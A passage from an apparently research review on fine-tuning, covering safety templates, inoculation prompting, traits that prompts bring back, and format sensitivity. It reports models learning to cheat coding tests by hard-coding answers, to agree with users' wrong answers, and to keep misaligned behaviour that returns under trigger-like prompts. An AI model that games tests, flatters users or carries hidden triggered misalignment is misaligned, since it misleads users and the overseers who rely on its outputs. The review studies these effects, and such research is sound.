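Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that the training template also affects whether a model stays safe. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems, which contained nothing harmful, then gave it 400 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, followed by the percentage of maths problems solved. The safety template puts Meta's recommended safety prompt before the plain one, and the Alpaca template comes from an instruction dataset of that name:

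| Template in training | Plain template in use | Alpaca template in use | Safety template in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 / 20.3 | 4.8 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 6.5 |
| Plain | 11.0 / 33.4 | 20.5 / 24.7 | 1.1 / 30.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.1 / 15.6 | 46.4 / 33.1 | 1.0 / 21.8 |
| Safety | 6.8 / 31.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 33.5 |

In every column, the model was most harmful when it had been trained with the same template used in testing. The maths skill could also depend on the template. After training with the Alpaca template, the model solved 33.1% of problems in that template but only 15.6% in the plain one, fewer than before training.

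A safety prompt worked much better if the model had not seen it during fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the requests when the prompt was used both during and after fine-tuning, and to 4.5% when it was used only afterwards. Lyu and colleagues recommend adding the prompt only after fine-tuning, though this lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points in their test.

Models trained with one safety prompt and deployed with another still became noticeably less safe, so using a different prompt is not enough by itself. Perhaps the maths data taught the models to comply after any safety prompt, which would weaken the link between such prompts and refusal. Lyu and colleagues did not test this explanation and say the mechanism is not well understood.

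Adding examples of refusals to the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers to similar requests. It worked less well for harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Llama still complied with 12% of these when the safety prompt was present during both training and use, and with 4% when it was present only during use.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

A developer can also exploit the tie between behaviour and prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer uses the training prompts to request an unwanted trait that the data contain, then leaves out the request when using the model. Two teams published papers on the method in October 2025, under the same main title.

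Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training prompts, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included the inoculating instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish on new prompts without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. With an instruction to write in capitals instead, it often used Spanish but rarely capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model fine-tuned on it without inoculation answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but a model with inoculation on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

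The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, or on unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned those narrow behaviours. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention flawed code did not protect against the effects of training on insecure code.

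Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested four cases in which the data teach a useful skill along with a bad habit:

- **Cheating on code.** Every training solution passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen-2-7B still wrote more correct programs than before training.
- **A misleading cue.** Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in training and tended to have low ones in the test. The best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy that Llama-3-8B lost by relying on the cue.
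- **Agreeing with users.** In the training data, the user's answer to a maths question was always right, so Gemma-2B learned to agree. Telling it during training that the user was correct reduced its agreement with wrong answers. Asking it to praise the user reduced only the praise.
- **Toxic replies.** Asking for mean replies during training made Qwen-2-7B's replies to Reddit posts less toxic.

In all four cases, unrelated instructions worked much less well. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

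### Less pressure to change

Both teams suggest that the inoculation prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. Wichers and colleagues express this in a simple model. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows the trait in context $C$. The starting model is $M_0$, the inoculated one is $M_s$, $C_0$ is an ordinary prompt and $C_s$ a prompt with the inoculation. If training brings the trait to its level in the data, $T^*$, and a fixed fraction $k$ of the change carries over to ordinary prompts, then

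$$T(M_s, C_0) = T(M_0, C_0) + k\,\big[T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\big]$$

Suppose the starting model scores 10 out of 100 for the trait on ordinary prompts, the training data scores 90, and $k = 0.8$. An inoculation prompt that raises the starting model's score to 70 leaves 20 points to learn. Of these, 16 carry over to ordinary prompts, so the final score there is 26. An irrelevant prompt leaves 80 points to learn, of which 64 carry over, so the final score is 74. Without any added prompt, the score would be 90.

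*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar account in terms of probabilities. Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% in the data and 1% under the starting model. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 4.4, measures how much training still has to change. If the inoculation prompt raises the model's probability to 40%, the logarithm falls to 0.7.

The simple model predicts that the prompts that most strongly elicit a trait before training will work best as inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between elicitation strength and protection in four of five cases. The prediction failed in the fifth case, where no prompt made Qwen-2-7B cheat on code before fine-tuning, but prompts that asked for cheating still protected it far better than unrelated prompts did. Those prompts may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the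 model's answers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts meant to elicit bad advice or broader misalignment often failed to do so in the starting models, perhaps because those models refused.

In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ from 32 combinations of training data, inoculation prompt and trait, and found it was consistently close to 1. Nearly all of what the model learned therefore carried over to ordinary prompts, so the protection must have come mostly from leaving the model less to learn.

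### Testing the mechanism

Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt works through what the model already associates with it. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the inoculation prompt. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob afterwards, but when they skipped the first stage, it spoke German as Bob too. The prompt therefore kept German from spreading to Bob only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. The strength of the effect varied between associations. In a version with capitals instead of German, "You are Bob" worked about as well as directly asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than directly asking for capitals.

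Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied the training signal in *Shifting the Gradient*. They trained the same Qwen model on malicious answers, which raised its score for "evil" behaviour to 91.7 out of 100, compared with 31.6 when they rotated three inoculation prompts. Random and neutral prompts left 97% and 95% of the trait in place, so not just any fixed cue can tie the behaviour to the training prompt. Prompts that asked for flattery left scores between 12 and 84.

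Inoculation also lowered the loss on the malicious answers, as the proposed mechanism requires. Grant and colleagues then measured how far training pushed the activations along a direction associated with the evil persona. The average cosine similarity between the push and this direction was 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with inoculation, so the two were barely aligned. Forcing this part of the gradient to be positive or negative changed how much of the trait the model learned. But removing it altogether left inoculation's protection intact, so reduced pressure in this direction is not the full explanation.

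Some evidence also suggests that inoculation ties the trait to the training prompt. When Grant and colleagues trained models on flattering answers, the final score was 94.1 without inoculation, 41.1 with prompts drawn at random from a set of three, and 5.6 on average with a single fixed prompt. The toy model above predicts that varied prompts protect less, because they make more of the learning general. Changing the system prompt between training and testing also removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation. However, a single prompt can also block harmless traits. In a dataset of malicious answers written in capitals, it stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

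### Traits that return

An inoculated model may still have the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" made inoculated insecure-code models misbehave again. The prompt "You write secure code" also did this to some degree, although it describes the opposite of what the models had learned.

They think inoculation also explains why training on insecure code written for teaching caused no broad misalignment in earlier work. Models trained on such code gave some misaligned answers when the system prompt said "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

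Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked which prompts bring a trait back. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as the inoculation prompt. The trained models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

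For other prompts, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before its answer with its average activations on the training examples. The more similar the activations were, the more often the model misbehaved, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity between the prompts' texts predicted misbehaviour less well (0.67). In a second test, with capital letters as the suppressed trait, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

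This evidence comes from inside the model, but it is only correlational. A prompt that asks for bad advice may both produce similar activations and directly cause bad behaviour, even in a model whose behaviour has no special tie to its training prompt.

Developers have tried to make the triggers harder to reach. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in clean examples paired with neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that reject the trait. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English request with a new token that users cannot type. They first train the token to stand for the trait while the model is frozen. They then use it as the inoculation prompt and delete it before deployment.

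Africa and Holmes tested this on three models with 27 to 32 billion weights. In the informative comparisons on their main tasks, typing the English request brought back misalignment in 12–32% of answers from models inoculated with English prompts and clean examples, compared with at most 8% from models inoculated with the new token. Their method failed to prevent flattery or harassment. An automated search with access to the weights also found strings that brought back part of the trait in two of the three models. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

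A trait tied to a special token can sometimes appear without it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that resembled the training context raised misalignment even when the token was absent. Synonyms and negated versions of the training prompt often raised it too, although the size of the effect varied widely between runs.

### Whether training on varied formats helps

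If training on one template ties a skill to that template, training on many should make the model less sensitive to formatting. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied details such as capitals, separators and option numbering, and compared LoRA training on varied formats with giving the original model two examples in the prompt.

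LoRA gave much higher accuracy, but it significantly reduced the spread between formats in only one of the eight models. It made no significant difference in six and increased the spread in one. Adding a penalty for giving different predictions in different formats made both accuracy and spread worse than with LoRA alone. *Batch calibration*, which needs no training, subtracts the model's average log-probability for each answer across a batch of questions, so that no answer has a constant advantage. It reduced the spread in six models.

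Seleznyov and colleagues also changed the conditions between training and testing:

- **New combinations of familiar formatting.** LoRA's accuracy and spread barely changed. Since it had seldom reduced sensitivity to begin with, this says little about whether robustness generalises.
- **Training on a different dataset.** LoRA's accuracy fell below that of the original model with two examples, so its earlier advantage depended on having trained on similar tasks.
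- **One answer correct 90% of the time.** All methods got worse, and batch calibration suffered most because it assumes that the answers are more evenly balanced. LoRA still ranked first on a measure suited to unbalanced data.

These results do not rule out a benefit from varied formats, because the comparison has no LoRA model trained on a single format, which might have been even more sensitive. But they are some evidence against the idea that strengthening a circuit makes a model less sensitive to wording, because accuracy rose a great deal while the spread usually did not fall.

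Larger models were less sensitive even without this training. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. A majority vote over several formats further reduced the spread of the two larger models in 19 of 20 cases.

### What a prompt-gated wrapper would explain

A wrapper could explain many of these findings if it acted only when the model's activations resembled those produced by the training prompt. Harmful answers would be most common when prompts used the training template, and inoculated traits would return under related prompts. The prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misbehaviour if the wrapper responded to the prompt's subject or form instead of its meaning. But such a wrapper would not explain why mT5 answered trivia questions with "True" or "False", since those prompts looked nothing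 like its training data.

A prompt that brings a trait back does not by itself show that fine-tuning created a gate. If $k = 1$ in the model proposed by Wichers and colleagues, training changes the trait equally with and without the inoculation prompt. The prompt then brings the trait back only because the starting model already followed it. Prompts that affect the tuned model but not the original one are better evidence. Examples are the cybersecurity prompt and the cues in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which made no difference before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice.

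The studies of format specialisation, safety templates and varied formats measured outputs or gradients, and none looked for a gate among the model's components. Researchers could test for one in inoculation by copying the activations that the inoculation prompt produces into a run without that prompt. If training created a gate, this should bring the trait back in the tuned model and have much less effect in the original model. Removing the components that carry those activations should then stop related prompts from triggering the trait.
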